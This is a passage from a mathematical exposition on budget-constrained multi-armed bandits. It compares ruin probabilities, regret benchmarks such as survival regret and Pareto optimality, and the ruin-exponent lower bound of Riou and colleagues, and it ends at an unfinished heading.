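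The clairvoyant policy is the best one available to an agent that knows every arm's distribution. Riou and colleagues suggest that it pulls the safest arm until some round and then the arm with the highest expected reward, and that the round must depend on T. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the agent pulls arm 2 until its budget first reaches b, then pulls arm 1 for the remaining rounds. Arm 2 takes 20 rounds on average to add one unit to the budget, and arm 1 would have earned two units in that time. Raising b by one therefore reduces the expected reward by one unit. But it also lowers the later probability of ruin from 0.8^b to 0.8^(b+1), a benefit proportional to the reward still to come, which depends on T.

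For T = 20,000, the best level is b = 27, which the agent reaches after about 360 rounds. For T = 1,000,000, it is b = 45, which the agent reaches after about 720 rounds. A tenfold increase in T raises the best level by only about ten units. For T = 20,000, the agent's expected total is about 1,973 units, compared with 1,732 from arm 1 alone and 998 from arm 2 alone.

The agent does better still if it can return to arm 2 whenever its budget falls to b or below. It can then try arm 1 sooner, and the best levels drop to 11 for T = 20,000 and 17 for T = 1,000,000. At the shorter horizon, this rule falls about 8 units short of the ceiling of 1,996, compared with 23 for the single switch.

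No fixed level works for every horizon. If the agent keeps b = 11 when T is 1,000,000, its extra probability of ruin is only 0.0007, but that lowers its expected earnings by about 73 units. For the same reason, no anytime policy can reach the ceiling exactly, even if it knows the arms. An agent that never pulls arm 1 earns at most 0.05 per round. If it ever pulls arm 1, it does so at some finite budget, which raises its probability of ruin above 0.5^9 by an amount that does not shrink as T grows. An anytime policy can still come arbitrarily close to the ceiling by waiting for a larger budget before it pulls arm 1.

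The agent cannot go broke once its budget exceeds the number of rounds left, B_t > T − t. If T is 8 or less, this holds from the start, and the informed agent should pull arm 1 in every round. If T is 20,000 and the agent earns about 0.1 per round, the condition holds only after about round 18,200. The risk of ruin is already negligible after the first few hundred rounds, so meeting the condition that late makes little difference.

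### Why UCB and Thompson sampling explore at the wrong time

Neither UCB1 nor Thompson sampling takes the budget into account. Two agents with the same rewards so far will make the same choices even if one has 2 units left and the other has 2,000.

Both policies explore most in the early rounds, when the budget is usually smallest. Suppose UCB1 faces the three arms, with its exploration bonus doubled because the rewards span two units instead of one. If each arm's average equalled its true mean, after 100 rounds the agent would have pulled arm 1 about 40 times, arm 2 about 36 times and arm 3 about 23 times. Those pulls would gain about one unit on average, with a standard deviation of about 8, nearly the whole starting budget. A hundred pulls of arm 2 would gain 5 units on average, with a standard deviation of less than 4.

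Each pull of arm 3 multiplies the lowest attainable probability of ruin by 1.4, so eight pulls at the start raise it from 0.2% to 2.9%. If the agent waits until its budget is 40, the same eight pulls leave it with a risk of ruin of about one in 70 billion, and it learns just as much about arm 3.

In the simulations by Riou and colleagues, UCB went broke in 10% of runs and a version of Thompson sampling in 30%. Better exploration would not be enough to fix this, because both policies also aim for the wrong arm at first. They estimate means, so they shift to arm 1 as evidence for it builds up, whatever the budget. An agent that pulled only arm 1 from the start would still go broke 13% of the time, compared with 0.2% for one that pulled only arm 2.

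Riou and colleagues conclude that a good policy should concentrate first on surviving and only later on finding the best-paying arm. They call this an exploitation–exploration–exploitation dilemma, because the agent first exploits whichever arm seems safe, explores once its budget allows, and then exploits the arm that pays best. Unlike the informed agent, a learning agent has to explore and doesn't know at the start which arm is safe, so it cannot in general match the informed agent's probability of ruin.

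### Rare large losses without a floor

Policies designed for low expected regret also have a weakness in ordinary bandits, where the agent cannot go broke. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) studied how regret varies from run to run under policies that match the logarithmic lower bound exactly, including Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, a refined version of UCB. They counted the regret of one run as the sum of the gaps over its pulls. For many continuous reward distributions, such as the normal, the probability that regret exceeds x falls only about as fast as 1/x, for x up to values proportional to T.

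Very high regret usually comes from bad luck on the best arm. If its first few rewards are poor, the agent takes it for an inferior arm and rarely pulls it again, so the mistake can last for most of the horizon. If the best arm's rewards look like draws from some worse distribution Q, a policy that matches the lower bound pulls that arm only about (log T)/D times, where D is the measure used in that bound, here applied to Q. The probability that n rewards from the real arm look like draws from Q is about e^(−nC), where C measures how much Q differs from the arm's true distribution. With n = (log T)/D, this becomes T^(−C/D). The failure is therefore most likely to happen through the Q with the smallest ratio C/D, which is never below 1. Overrating an inferior arm for most of the horizon is much less likely, because it requires good luck over a number of pulls proportional to T, and the probability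 of that falls exponentially in T.

Large losses are less likely when rewards take only a few values, though their probability still falls as a power of T. For two arms that win with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, Fan and Glynn's formula gives an exponent of ln 0.4/ln 0.6, or about 1.8. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) gives the exact exponent for another UCB policy when rewards come from any known finite set, such as −1, 0 and +1. For the three arms above, its formula gives an exponent of about 1.08 for the event that the agent pulls arm 2 far too often, which is close to the worst possible value of 1.

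More exploration makes these losses rarer. Fan and Glynn show that exploring 1 + b times as much raises the exponent from 1 to at least 1 + b. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) shows that if a policy is allowed much higher expected regret, of order T^β on each fixed problem, the probability of a regret proportional to T can fall exponentially in T^β, ignoring logarithmic factors. For smaller losses, the probability of a regret above x still falls exponentially in T^β if the agent knows T, but only exponentially in x^β if it doesn't.

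None of this prevents early ruin. In the three-arm example, an agent that always pulls arm 1 has zero ordinary regret in every run, yet with B = 9 it goes broke 13% of the time. This measure of regret counts pulls of inferior arms and ignores random variation in the rewards. It also gives a bad pull in round 5 the same weight as one in round 15,000.

The two dangers also contribute differently to expected regret as the horizon T grows. If the probability of losing a fixed fraction of T is about 1/T, these losses add a roughly constant amount. The probability of early ruin does not shrink as T grows, so ruin adds an amount proportional to T.

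The remedy for rare large losses may even make early ruin more likely. In *Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu propose a policy that pulls every arm in turn and discards an arm once the evidence against it is strong enough. They advise more exploration at the beginning and more exploitation afterwards. This protects the agent from giving up on a good arm after a few poor rewards, and in an ordinary bandit the extra early pulls lose little reward. They did not study a floor, but with the three arms and a budget of 9, pulling every arm equally loses an average of 0.017 per round, so an agent that kept doing so would be certain to go broke.

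## Changing what a policy is compared with

No policy can keep its regret sublinear on every set of arms when it is compared with the best policy for those arms, but regret can be measured against other benchmarks. *Open Problem* left unresolved how to define regret meaningfully for an agent whose goal is both to earn and to avoid ruin, and later papers have proposed several definitions.

Changing the benchmark doesn't change which policy is better on any single problem, because the benchmark cancels out when one policy's regret is subtracted from another's. But a policy can meet the standard of sublinear regret against one benchmark and have linear regret against another. The choice of benchmark can also matter when someone has to weigh a loss on one set of arms against a loss on another.

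### The clairvoyant policy

The most demanding benchmark is the clairvoyant policy, and regret against it is the whole price of not knowing the arms.

Every policy has linear regret against the clairvoyant policy on some problems. This follows from the impossibility proof, where linear regret was unavoidable against an agent that always pulls the best arm, because the clairvoyant policy earns at least as much as that agent. Sublinear regret is therefore no longer a useful test, since a careful learner fails it just as an agent that ignores every reward does.

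This regret also combines losses that a better policy would avoid with losses that no policy could avoid. With the two arms that win with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, a budget of 3 and a million rounds, an informed agent would earn 140,700 units. An agent that doesn't know which arm is which must expect to lose about 52,000 of those units, as calculated below. A policy that loses 55,000 is therefore close to the best available, but it looks like a failure if judged by regret alone.

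### The gambler-bandit definition

Perotto and colleagues wanted one score that counts both slow learning and ruin. Their rewards are always +1 or −1, so the best-paying arm is also the safest, and they compare each policy with always pulling that arm. Let ω be the probability that the policy lasts T rounds, and ω* the same probability for the best arm. Let p_max be the best arm's winning probability, p_i that of arm i, and N_i the number of times the policy pulls arm i. Their normalised relative regret is

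(ω/ω*) × Σ_i [(p_max − p_i)/p_max] × E[N_i]/T + (ω* − ω)/ω*.

The first term is the ordinary loss from pulling inferior arms, scaled down because only survivors incur it. The second term is the share of survival that the policy gives up. The score runs from 0, for always pulling the best arm, to 1, for certain ruin.

Dividing by the best arm's performance makes problems with different payoffs easier to compare, but it doesn't remove the linear loss. With the 0.6 and 0.4 arms and a budget of 3, a wrong first pull lowers the probability of survival by 7%, so the score stays at 0.07 or more however long the horizon is.

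The first term is also wrongly scaled, because it uses winning probabilities, while an arm that wins with probability p earns 2p − 1 per round on average. In the ten-arm simulation, the best arm won 55% of the time and the weakest arm with a positive mean won 50.6%. Always pulling the weaker arm loses 89% of the best arm's reward while the agent survives, but the formula counts this as an 8% loss. With the reported survival rates, this policy scores about 0.73 under the formula and 0.97 if mean rewards are used instead.

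Perotto and colleagues reported 0.94 for it because they scored the simulations differently. Their score was one minus the ratio of the policy's final budget to the best arm's. This measures reward correctly, except that it includes the starting budget.

A combined score can also hide why one policy beats another. In the same simulations, the policy that pulls the arm with the highest total reward so far went broke more often than Thompson sampling but still scored better, 0.74 against 0.77, so its surviving runs must have earned more over the 5,000 rounds.

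### Survival regret

Instead of comparing the agent with one that knows the arms, Riou and colleagues proposed in 2022 a benchmark that already allows for some unavoidable ruin:

survival regret = (1 − p*) μ* T − Rew_T(π).

Here μ* is still the highest mean reward of any arm. p* is a probability of ruin that depends on the arms, chosen so that no policy can match it on every problem and achieve a lower one on some. The benchmark describes a hypothetical agent that is ruined with probability p* and otherwise earns μ* in every round.

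Separating the runs that last beyond round T from the others shows when survival regret can be sublinear. Up to a term that doesn't grow with T, it equals

(P(τ ≤ T) − p*) μ* T + P(τ > T) × (μ* T − E[X_1 + … + X_T | τ > T]).

The first part is the loss from a probability of ruin above p*, and the second is what the survivors lose by not earning μ* in every round. Survival regret is therefore sublinear if the policy's probability of ruin approaches p* and its survivors' average reward approaches μ*. Riou and colleagues verify the two conditions separately for a policy that knows the horizon. It meets both when rewards are −1, 0 or +1 and the budget is a multiple of the number of arms.

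The 2024 journal version uses "survival regret" in two senses. According to its abstract, no policy can achieve sublinear survival regret, which is true if the benchmark is the best policy for the given arms. But its experiments section defines survival regret by the 2022 formula, with a p* that treats all arms alike. By that definition, the paper's own policy has sublinear survival regret under the conditions just given. From here on, "survival regret" means the shortfall from (1 − p*) μ* T.

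In the three-arm example with a budget of 9, this p* is 0.064, so the benchmark is 0.0936 per round, compared with 0.087 for the best single arm. A policy with sublinear survival regret therefore beats every policy that commits to one arm. It still earns about 0.006 per round less than the clairvoyant policy, or 124 units over 20,000 rounds, and survival regret doesn't include that difference.

The benchmark also depends on which of many valid p* one chooses. Suppose the budget is 4 and the arms win with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. One valid p* sets the ruin probability at 0.444 whichever arm is the good one. Another favours arm 1, with a ruin probability of 0.296 if arm 1 is good and 0.667 if arm 2 is. A policy that matches the second p* has sublinear survival regret relative to it. Relative to the first, its regret rises by 0.044 per round if arm 2 is good and falls by 0.030 per round if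 arm 1 is. Survival regret can therefore be negative, and a value near zero shows only that the policy matched the chosen p*.

### Pareto optimality

In the journal version, Riou and colleagues compare policies directly with each other instead of choosing a benchmark, using the relative regret rate Reg(π‖π′) from the impossibility theorem. A positive rate means that π does worse than π′ by an amount proportional to T at infinitely many horizons, and a negative rate means that π does better by such an amount at every sufficiently long horizon.

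A policy π is Pareto-optimal if every rival that gives a positive rate on some problem, meaning a linear advantage over π, gives a negative rate on another. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule out such a policy, because the rival that beats π on one set of arms may do badly on others. Riou and colleagues prove that a policy that knows the horizon can be Pareto-optimal when rewards are −1, 0 or +1.

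(Taken literally, the definition has a flaw. A rival may use T, so it can copy π at odd horizons and always pull some fixed arm at even ones. If the arm is chosen as in the impossibility proof, the rival wins at infinitely many even horizons on some problem. But since the two policies are level at every odd horizon, the rate is never negative on any problem, and so π fails the test, whatever policy it is. The remedy is to count only the horizons at which the rival wins.)

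The criterion doesn't account for differences that are sublinear in T. Two policies count as equal even if one wastes √T more rounds than the other, which is 1,000 rounds in a million. It also doesn't account for how large the gains and losses are or how plausible the problems are. A rival could earn far more on nearly every realistic set of arms, and π could still meet the criterion by doing slightly better on one strange set.

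### Always pulling the same arm

Pareto-optimality may also be too easy to achieve. Consider first the case where policies are judged only by their probability of ruin. An agent that always pulls arm 1, whatever its rewards, is then Pareto-optimal. Any policy that behaves differently must pull another arm after some sequence of rewards from arm 1. Suppose arm 1 has a positive mean and can give any of the three rewards, while every other arm always loses. The second policy has a positive chance of reaching that sequence and then pulling an arm that can only harm it, so it is more likely to go broke on this problem than the agent that always pulls arm 1. No other policy can therefore do at least as well as the fixed-arm policy on every problem.

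The fixed-arm policy, which always pulls arm 1, fails when judged by regret. Consider a second policy that pulls arm 1 until its budget reaches T^(1/4), then runs UCB1 on all the arms. If arm 1 has a positive mean, the second policy survives as often as the fixed-arm policy in the limit, because UCB1's losses while learning grow only like log T and are small compared with a budget of T^(1/4). Its average reward then approaches μ*, while the fixed-arm policy still earns arm 1's mean. If arm 1 has a mean of zero or less, neither policy earns anything of order T. The second policy is therefore never worse by an amount linear in T, and is sometimes better.

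A similar objection applies here, because this rival is itself Pareto-optimal when the comparison is limited to horizons at which a challenger wins. The runs it survives already average μ*, so a challenger could earn more on some problem only by surviving more often. To do that, it would have to try other arms while its budget was small, and it would then earn less than the rival on the problem where those arms always lose. So an agent can stake its entire starting budget on arm 1, for no reason, and still pass the test. If arm 1 has a mean of zero or less, the agent is almost certain to go broke, however good the other arms are.

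The usual reply is to require a policy to treat the arms equally. Riou and colleagues remark that an agent with no prior information has no reason to risk much more of its budget on one arm than on another, and by convention they divide the budget as evenly as possible. More generally, a policy treats the arms equally if swapping their labels only swaps the labels in its choices.

Shuffling the labels at random before play makes any policy satisfy this. The policy's expected reward under every labelling then equals the average of its original expected rewards over all labellings, so shuffling never lowers its expected reward under the worst labelling. The table shows the effect for the 0.6 and 0.4 arms with a budget of 3. In the divided policies, the agent stops pulling an arm once it has lost that arm's part of the budget, so it goes broke only if it loses both parts.

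| Policy | Reward per round if arm 1 is good | Reward per round if arm 2 is good |
|---|---|---|
| Informed agent | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Always arm 1 | 0.141 | 0 |
| Always the same arm, chosen by a coin toss | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 2 units for arm 1, 1 unit for arm 2 | 0.111 | 0.067 |
| 2 units for one arm, 1 for the other, chosen by a coin toss | 0.089 | 0.089 |

Equal treatment alone is not enough either. It excludes policies that favour an arm without evidence, but it allows the agent that tosses a coin and then sticks to one arm. The Pareto criterion, which excludes policies that waste budget, rules out that agent. Let x and y be the probabilities that arm 1 and arm 2, pulled alone, ever lose one unit more than they have won. With a budget of three units, committing to a random arm leads to ruin with probability (x³ + y³)/2, while dividing the budget 2–1 at random leads to ruin with probability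 (x²y + xy²)/2. The first exceeds the second by (x − y)²(x + y)/2, which is never negative, so dividing the budget is at least as safe for any two arms with rewards of −1, 0 and +1, and safer whenever x and y differ.

Treating strategies equally is reasonable only to the extent that an investor lacks information about which is better. An investor with good evidence for one strategy should give it more of the budget, and how much more depends on how strong the evidence is.

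### Averaging over a prior

A Bayesian agent gives each possible problem a prior probability and chooses the policy with the highest average reward under that prior. The benchmark doesn't affect this choice, because subtracting its average reward changes every policy's score by the same amount. If the set of problems is finite and each has positive probability, the chosen policy also meets the Pareto criterion, meaning that no other policy can do better on one problem without doing worse on another.

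Suppose an agent with a budget of 3 knows that one arm wins with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, but considers either order equally likely. A clairvoyant policy, which knows the order, survives with probability 0.704. The agent's first pull is wrong half the time, and a wrong first pull followed by perfect play gives 0.654. The agent's survival probability is therefore at most (0.704 + 0.654)/2 = 0.679, so even the best Bayesian policy has linear regret against the clairvoyant policy.

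The bound is generous because it assumes that the agent learns the order for certain after one pull. The exact value follows from a result in *Two-armed bandits with a goal, II. Dependent arms* (Berry and Fristedt, 1980). Berry and Fristedt studied a gambler who wins or loses one unit per round and wants to reach an upper target before hitting a lower limit. The gambler knows the two winning probabilities, α and β, but not which arm has which. A myopic gambler always pulls the arm that is more likely to win the next round. Berry and Fristedt proved that this is optimal when α = 0 and when α + β = 1, but found a counterexample showing that it is not optimal for all α and β. The arms here satisfy α + β = 1, and if the upper target is infinite, the gambler's aim is to survive.

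To find the myopic agent's chance of survival, write S(b) for that chance when its budget is b and the evidence is evenly balanced. It pulls either arm, wins with probability 1/2, and now favours one arm with probability 0.6 of being right. A win on the favoured arm then strengthens the evidence by one step, and a loss weakens it by one step. By the gambler's ruin formula, the evidence never returns to balance with probability 1/3 if the favoured arm is good, and it always returns if that arm is bad. So it never returns with probability 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, and in that case the agent survives for good. If it does return, the agent has lost one unit since the pull that broke the balance, which leaves a budget of b if that pull was a win and b − 2 if it was a loss. For b of 2 or more,

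S(b) = 0.2 + 0.4 S(b) + 0.4 S(b − 2),

or S(b) = 1/3 + (2/3) S(b − 2). With a budget of 1, a first loss means ruin, so S(1) = 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 S(1)), which gives S(1) = 1/6. Therefore S(3) = 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9, or 0.444.

Over a million rounds, the best Bayesian policy earns about 88,900 units on average and an informed agent about 140,700. The regret, 51,900 here, grows linearly in T, but no policy has a smaller average regret under this prior. The unavoidable mistake in the first round accounts for less than a tenth of the regret. The rest arises because the agent learns little from a few more rewards about which arm is good, and it may be ruined before it finds out.

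The same figure shows a problem with survival regret when the budget doesn't divide evenly among the arms. With a budget of 3 and two arms, the formula in the journal version's experiments gives p* = (2/3)^1.5, or 0.544, so the benchmark survives with probability 0.456 in either order. No policy's survival probability can average more than 0.444 over the two orders. Every policy therefore has linear survival regret in at least one order, though the loss is only about 2,200 units per million rounds on average.

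The main weakness of the Bayesian criterion is its dependence on the prior. Suppose the agent believes with probability 0.75 that arm 1 is the good one, which gives odds of 3 to 1. Each loss on arm 1 divides the odds by 1.5, so after two losses they are still 1.33 to 1 in its favour, and a third loss ends play. Early wins raise both the odds and the budget, so the agent never has a reason to switch before it goes broke. It always pulls arm 1, as does any agent whose initial odds exceed 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 0.69. The fixed-arm policy that looked arbitrary under the Pareto criterion is thus the best policy for an agent with moderately strong evidence, even though it makes ruin certain if that evidence is misleading.

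### Preparing for the worst problem

An agent that doesn't trust any prior can instead choose the policy with the best result on its worst problem. If only the order of the 0.6 and 0.4 arms is unknown, this gives the same answer as equal prior odds. A policy's survival probability in its worse order can't exceed its average over the two orders, which is at most 4/9. A myopic agent that breaks ties by tossing a coin reaches 4/9 in both orders.

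Worst-case reward over all possible problems cannot separate a good policy from a bad one, because if every arm always loses, every policy loses the same amount. Worst-case regret avoids this by comparing each policy with the informed agent, which also loses everything on that problem. Unlike the Bayesian average, however, worst-case regret depends on the choice of benchmark.

With two arms that win with probabilities p and 1 − p in unknown order, and a budget of 3, the smallest loss that a policy can guarantee in both orders, compared with an informed agent, is

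Δ(1 − Δ)²(1 + 2Δ) / (2(1 + Δ))

per round in the long run, where Δ = (1 − p)/p. This is largest, at about 0.093, when the arms win 73% and 27% of the time. Whatever the policy, its worst-case regret over a million rounds is therefore at least about 93,000 units, apart from terms that are small relative to T. In ordinary bandits, worst-case regret can be kept to order √T.

If the loss is instead measured as a share of the informed agent's reward, as Perotto and colleagues do in their score, the worst case is a different pair of arms. When the arms succeed 73% and 27% of the time, the unavoidable loss is 21% of that reward. At 60% and 40% it is 37%, and it approaches 50% as both arms approach a fair coin. An agent that minimises its worst loss in units would therefore prepare for arms that are easy to tell apart and yield a lot, while one that minimises its worst proportional loss would prepare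 for arms that are almost impossible to tell apart and yield almost nothing.

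## How low the probability of ruin can be kept

Survival regret depends on p*, a probability of ruin that no policy can match on every problem and beat on some. Riou and colleagues calculate p* from one number per arm, the ruin exponent γ, the rate at which an arm's probability of ruin falls as the budget grows. For rewards of −1, 0 and +1, the gambler's ruin formula gives this rate. Their definition of γ also covers other rewards, and they use it to prove that an agent that doesn't know its arms has to accept a much higher risk of ruin than one that does.

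### The likeliest way to lose a budget

An arm with a positive mean ruins an agent only if its rewards look, for a while, like those of a losing arm. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how unlikely this is. For two distributions Q and F it is

KL(Q‖F) = Σ_x Q(x) ln(Q(x)/F(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible rewards x. It is zero if Q and F are the same and positive otherwise. It is the quantity C in Fan and Glynn's account of rare large losses, so n rewards from F look like typical draws from Q with probability roughly e^(−n·KL(Q‖F)).

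Suppose an arm wins with probability 0.6 and loses otherwise, and the agent has a budget of 10. The agent can use up this budget through a long series of results typical of a slightly bad arm or a short series typical of a terrible one.

| Winning probability that the arm imitates | Pulls needed to lose 10 units | Divergence per pull | Divergence per unit lost | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
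| 0.45 | 100 | 0.046 | 0.457 | 0.0104 |
| 0.40 | 50 | 0.081 | 0.405 | 0.0173 |
| 0.30 | 25 | 0.184 | 0.459 | 0.0101 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.0001 |

A very bad arm is hard to imitate even for a few pulls, and a slightly bad one has to be imitated for too long. The likeliest way to lose is the one with the smallest divergence per unit lost, and this minimum is the ruin exponent:

γ(F) = inf KL(Q‖F) / E_Q[−X], over all Q with a negative mean.

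Here E_Q[−X] is the average loss per pull under Q, and "inf" means the greatest lower bound, which is an ordinary minimum when the arm has a positive mean.

If F has a negative mean, it can serve as Q, so the divergence and the exponent γ are both zero. The exponent is also zero when F has a mean of exactly zero, because the divergence shrinks faster than the loss as Q approaches F. The rewards of an arm that never loses cannot resemble those of a losing arm, and the analysis again excludes such arms.

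### Calculating the exponent

For an arm with a positive mean that sometimes loses, the moment-generating function E[e^(λX)] equals 1 at λ = 0 and at exactly one other value of λ, which is negative. The ruin exponent γ is the absolute value of that second root, so it satisfies E[e^(−γX)] = 1.

To see why, multiply the probability of each reward x by e^(−γx). This makes losses more likely and wins less likely, and the new probabilities still add up to 1 because of the equation for γ. Call the new distribution Q. Since ln(Q(x)/F(x)) = −γx, its divergence from F is γ times its average loss, which gives a ratio of exactly γ. For any other distribution Q′ with a negative mean,

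KL(Q′‖F) = KL(Q′‖Q) + γ E_Q′[−X],

and the first term on the right is never negative, so no other ratio is smaller.

Now let the arm pay +1 with probability p and −1 with probability q, where p > q > 0, and 0 otherwise. Writing z for e^λ, the equation for the root is

pz + (1 − p − q) + q/z = 1,

which rearranges to (z − 1)(pz − q) = 0, the same equation that gave the gambler's ruin formula. The second root is z = q/p, and therefore

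γ = ln(p/q).

The distribution Q swaps the arm's probabilities, paying +1 with probability q and −1 with probability p, so ruin most likely happens through a run of rewards that looks as if it came from Q. For the arm in the table that wins with probability 0.6, that is a run in which it wins about 40% of the time. The rough probability in that row is also the exact probability of ruin, e^(−10γ) = (2/3)^10 = 0.0173.

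The three arms from the simulations by Riou and colleagues have exponents of ln 1.25 = 0.223, ln 2 = 0.693 and 0. Arm 2, the safest, has the highest exponent. (Their description of the experiment has it the other way round and gives the safest arm the lowest γ, which must be a slip.)

### The bound for an agent that does not know its arms

Choose positive weights α_1, …, α_K that add up to 1, one for each arm. Theorem 10 in the January 2024 preprint by Riou and colleagues uses these weights to define a benchmark for the probability of ruin:

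p_α(F) = exp(−B(α_1γ_1 + … + α_Kγ_K)).

F now stands for the distributions of all K arms, and γ_k is the exponent of arm k. The theorem covers arms that pay −1, 0 or +1 and sometimes lose. For these arms, if a policy's probability of ruin is below the benchmark p_α(F) for some F, it is above p_α(F′) for some other F′.

The budget must also be a whole number, but the theorem as printed omits this condition. With a single arm and B = 2.5, the agent goes broke exactly when an agent with 3 units would. If the arm has a positive mean, the agent's probability of ruin is therefore (q/p)³, which is lower than the benchmark of (q/p)^2.5. If the mean is zero or less, both probabilities are 1. The agent's probability of ruin is thus sometimes below the benchmark and never above it.

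When every α_kB is a whole number, the factor exp(−α_kBγ_k) is the probability that arm k, played alone with a budget of α_kB, ever loses that budget. The benchmark is the product of these factors, so it is the probability that all the arms would lose their separate budgets.

### Why a policy can still beat the bound on one problem

An ordinary lower bound holds for every policy on each problem. For a given set of arms, the highest such bound is the clairvoyant policy's probability of ruin, because some policy happens to favour the safest arm from the start and does just as well. Theorem 10 is weaker than a bound of p_α on every problem would be, since it allows a policy's probability of ruin to be below p_α on some problems as long as it is above p_α on others.

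For the three arms with a budget of 9 and equal weights, the benchmark is 0.8³ × 0.5³ × 1 = 0.064. An agent willing to lose 2 units on arm 1, 6 on arm 2 and 1 on arm 3 has a probability of ruin of 0.8² × 0.5⁶ × 1 = 0.01, less than a sixth of the benchmark. But if arm 2 were reversed, so that it lost twice as often as it won, only arm 1 would have a positive mean. The same agent would then be ruined with probability 0.8² = 0.64, while the benchmark would be 0.8³ = 0.512.

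The theorem doesn't specify how much worse the policy must be on the other problem, or how plausible that problem is. In this example the agent gains a factor of more than six on one set of arms and loses a factor of 1.25 on another. This would be an attractive trade if the agent had reason to think arm 2 was good.

The weights can also be chosen freely, and different weights give different benchmarks. Equal weights have no special status in the theorem. With weights of 2/9, 6/9 and 1/9, the agent in the example matches its benchmark exactly on every problem.

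### How the proof works

For any policy and any set of arms, the proof begins with an imaginary version of the problem in which every arm loses money on average. It swaps the chances of winning and losing for each arm with a positive mean, and leaves the losing arms unchanged. An arm with a mean of exactly zero needs a small change to make it a losing arm too. In this version, the agent is certain to go broke whatever it does.

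Let L_k be the agent's net loss on arm k by the time of ruin. These losses add up to exactly the budget B. Let β_k be the average value of L_k/B, the fraction of the budget that the agent loses on arm k. The β_k add up to 1, and none is negative because each pull of any arm loses on average.

The true arms can produce the same rewards by bad luck. On a reversed arm, a loss has probability p_k, while on the true arm it has probability q_k. Each loss therefore makes the history less likely under the true arm by a factor of q_k/p_k, and each win makes it more likely by the inverse factor. Rewards of zero make no difference. The probability of a history under the true arms is thus its probability under the reversed arms multiplied by

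exp(−(γ_1L_1 + … + γ_KL_K)).

Arms that were losing from the start contribute nothing to the sum, since their exponents are zero.

Riou and colleagues use this idea for large budgets and for any rewards between −1 and +1. When B is large, the average reward from the imaginary arms is almost certain to be close to its expected value, and ruin comes within a number of rounds proportional to B. The number of pulls of each arm can then take only polynomially many combinations of values. At least one of these combinations must have a probability that does not shrink exponentially in B. They take the β_k from that combination and calculate how likely the true arms are to imitate it. With the best choice of imaginary arms, this gives a probability of ruin of at least about

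exp(−B(β_1γ_1 + … + β_Kγ_K)).

The fractions β_k depend only on what the policy does when all the arms lose, and this forces the trade-off. If the policy is below the benchmark for the original arms, the sum of the β_kγ_k must be larger than the sum of the α_kγ_k, so some arm's share of the losses is larger than its weight. Since both sets of fractions add up to 1, another arm, j, must have a share smaller than its weight, β_j < α_j.

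A new problem keeps arm j as it was and uses the losing versions of all the others. Reversing every arm with a positive mean in this problem gives the same imaginary problem as before, so the agent divides its losses in the same way. Its probability of ruin in the new problem is therefore at least about exp(−Bβ_jγ_j). This is higher than the benchmark for that problem, exp(−Bα_jγ_j), so the policy does worse than the benchmark. In the example above, arm j was arm 1, because it took two ninths of the losses instead of a third.

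(Arm j may have had a negative mean in the original problem. The new problem then uses the good arm of which it is the reverse or, if it never wins, an arm that loses only very rarely.)

An agent that gives up early on an arm saves money if the arm is bad and loses a chance of survival if the arm is good but unlucky. The agent cannot tell these cases apart while the arm is losing.

### From large budgets to every budget

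The argument for large budgets leaves out terms that are small relative to B. This is a serious gap, since Riou and colleagues are interested mainly in small budgets, where ruin is most likely. They close the gap by playing the same policy repeatedly.

The result for large budgets also rules out any policy for a budget of 9 whose probability of ruin is never above the benchmark and is 5% below it on one set of arms. If such a policy existed, an agent with 900 units could follow it until it had lost 9, then forget everything it had seen and start again, for up to 100 attempts in all. It would go broke only if all 100 attempts failed, so its probability of ruin would be the hundredth power of the original one. The benchmark for 900 units is also the hundredth power of the benchmark for 9. The agent's probability of ruin would therefore never be above the benchmark, and on that one set of arms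 it would be only 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, of the benchmark. With more repetitions this advantage would grow exponentially in the budget, which contradicts the result for large budgets.

This step relies on subadditivity. An agent with a combined budget of B_1 + B_2 can play the two budgets one after the other, so the logarithm of its probability of ruin can be kept at or below the sum of the two separate logarithms. For rewards of −1, 0 and +1 this works without any loss, because each attempt ends exactly when its 9 units are gone.

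These rewards also allow a shorter proof that needs neither large budgets nor repetition. Adding up the probabilities of all the histories that end in ruin shows that the true probability of ruin equals the average of exp(−Σγ_kL_k) in the imaginary problem. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The probability of ruin is therefore at least exp(−BΣβ_kγ_k) for every whole-number budget, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

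The shorter proof also explains why many policies have a probability of ruin far above the bound. The two sides of Jensen's inequality are equal only if Σγ_kL_k is the same in every losing history. Consider an agent that tosses a coin in every round to choose between two arms that win with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. In the imaginary problem it loses half its budget on each arm on average, which gives a lower bound of (2/3)^(B/2). But in the real problem it wins each round with probability 0.5, so it is certain to go broke. To reach the bound for all sets of arms, a policy has to keep each arm to its share of the losses in every losing history, and some policies do.

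### The price of not knowing the arms

With the three arms and a budget of 9, the clairvoyant policy's probability of ruin is about 0.002, compared with 0.064 for a policy at the equal-weight benchmark. The extra risk lowers expected reward by about 0.062 × 0.1 × T = 0.0062T.

A larger budget reduces both probabilities, but at different rates. The clairvoyant policy's exponent is that of the safest arm, 0.693, so each extra unit of budget halves its risk. An agent that divides its losses equally has an exponent of 0.305, the average for the three arms, so each extra unit reduces its risk by only about a quarter. It would need a budget of about 20 to reduce its probability of ruin to 0.002, which the clairvoyant policy achieves with a budget of 9.

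Every bad arm lowers this average. If only one arm has a positive mean, the agent needs K times the clairvoyant policy's budget for the same probability of ruin. With B = 20 and a single arm that wins with probability 0.6, the probability of ruin is 0.0003. Adding one losing arm raises the benchmark to (2/3)^10 = 0.017, and adding nine raises it to (2/3)² = 0.44. It doesn't matter how bad the extra arms are, because an agent that doesn't know an arm is hopeless has to allow for the possibility that it is good and has merely started badly.

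The probability of ruin can stay high even when several arms are moderately good. In the ten-arm simulation by Perotto and colleagues, five arms had a positive mean, but the benchmark probability of ruin with one unit per arm is still 0.57, compared with 0.13 for always pulling the best arm. Thompson sampling ended in ruin in 64% of runs, and much of this would therefore have been hard to avoid without some information about the arms.

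### Rewards anywhere between −1 and +1

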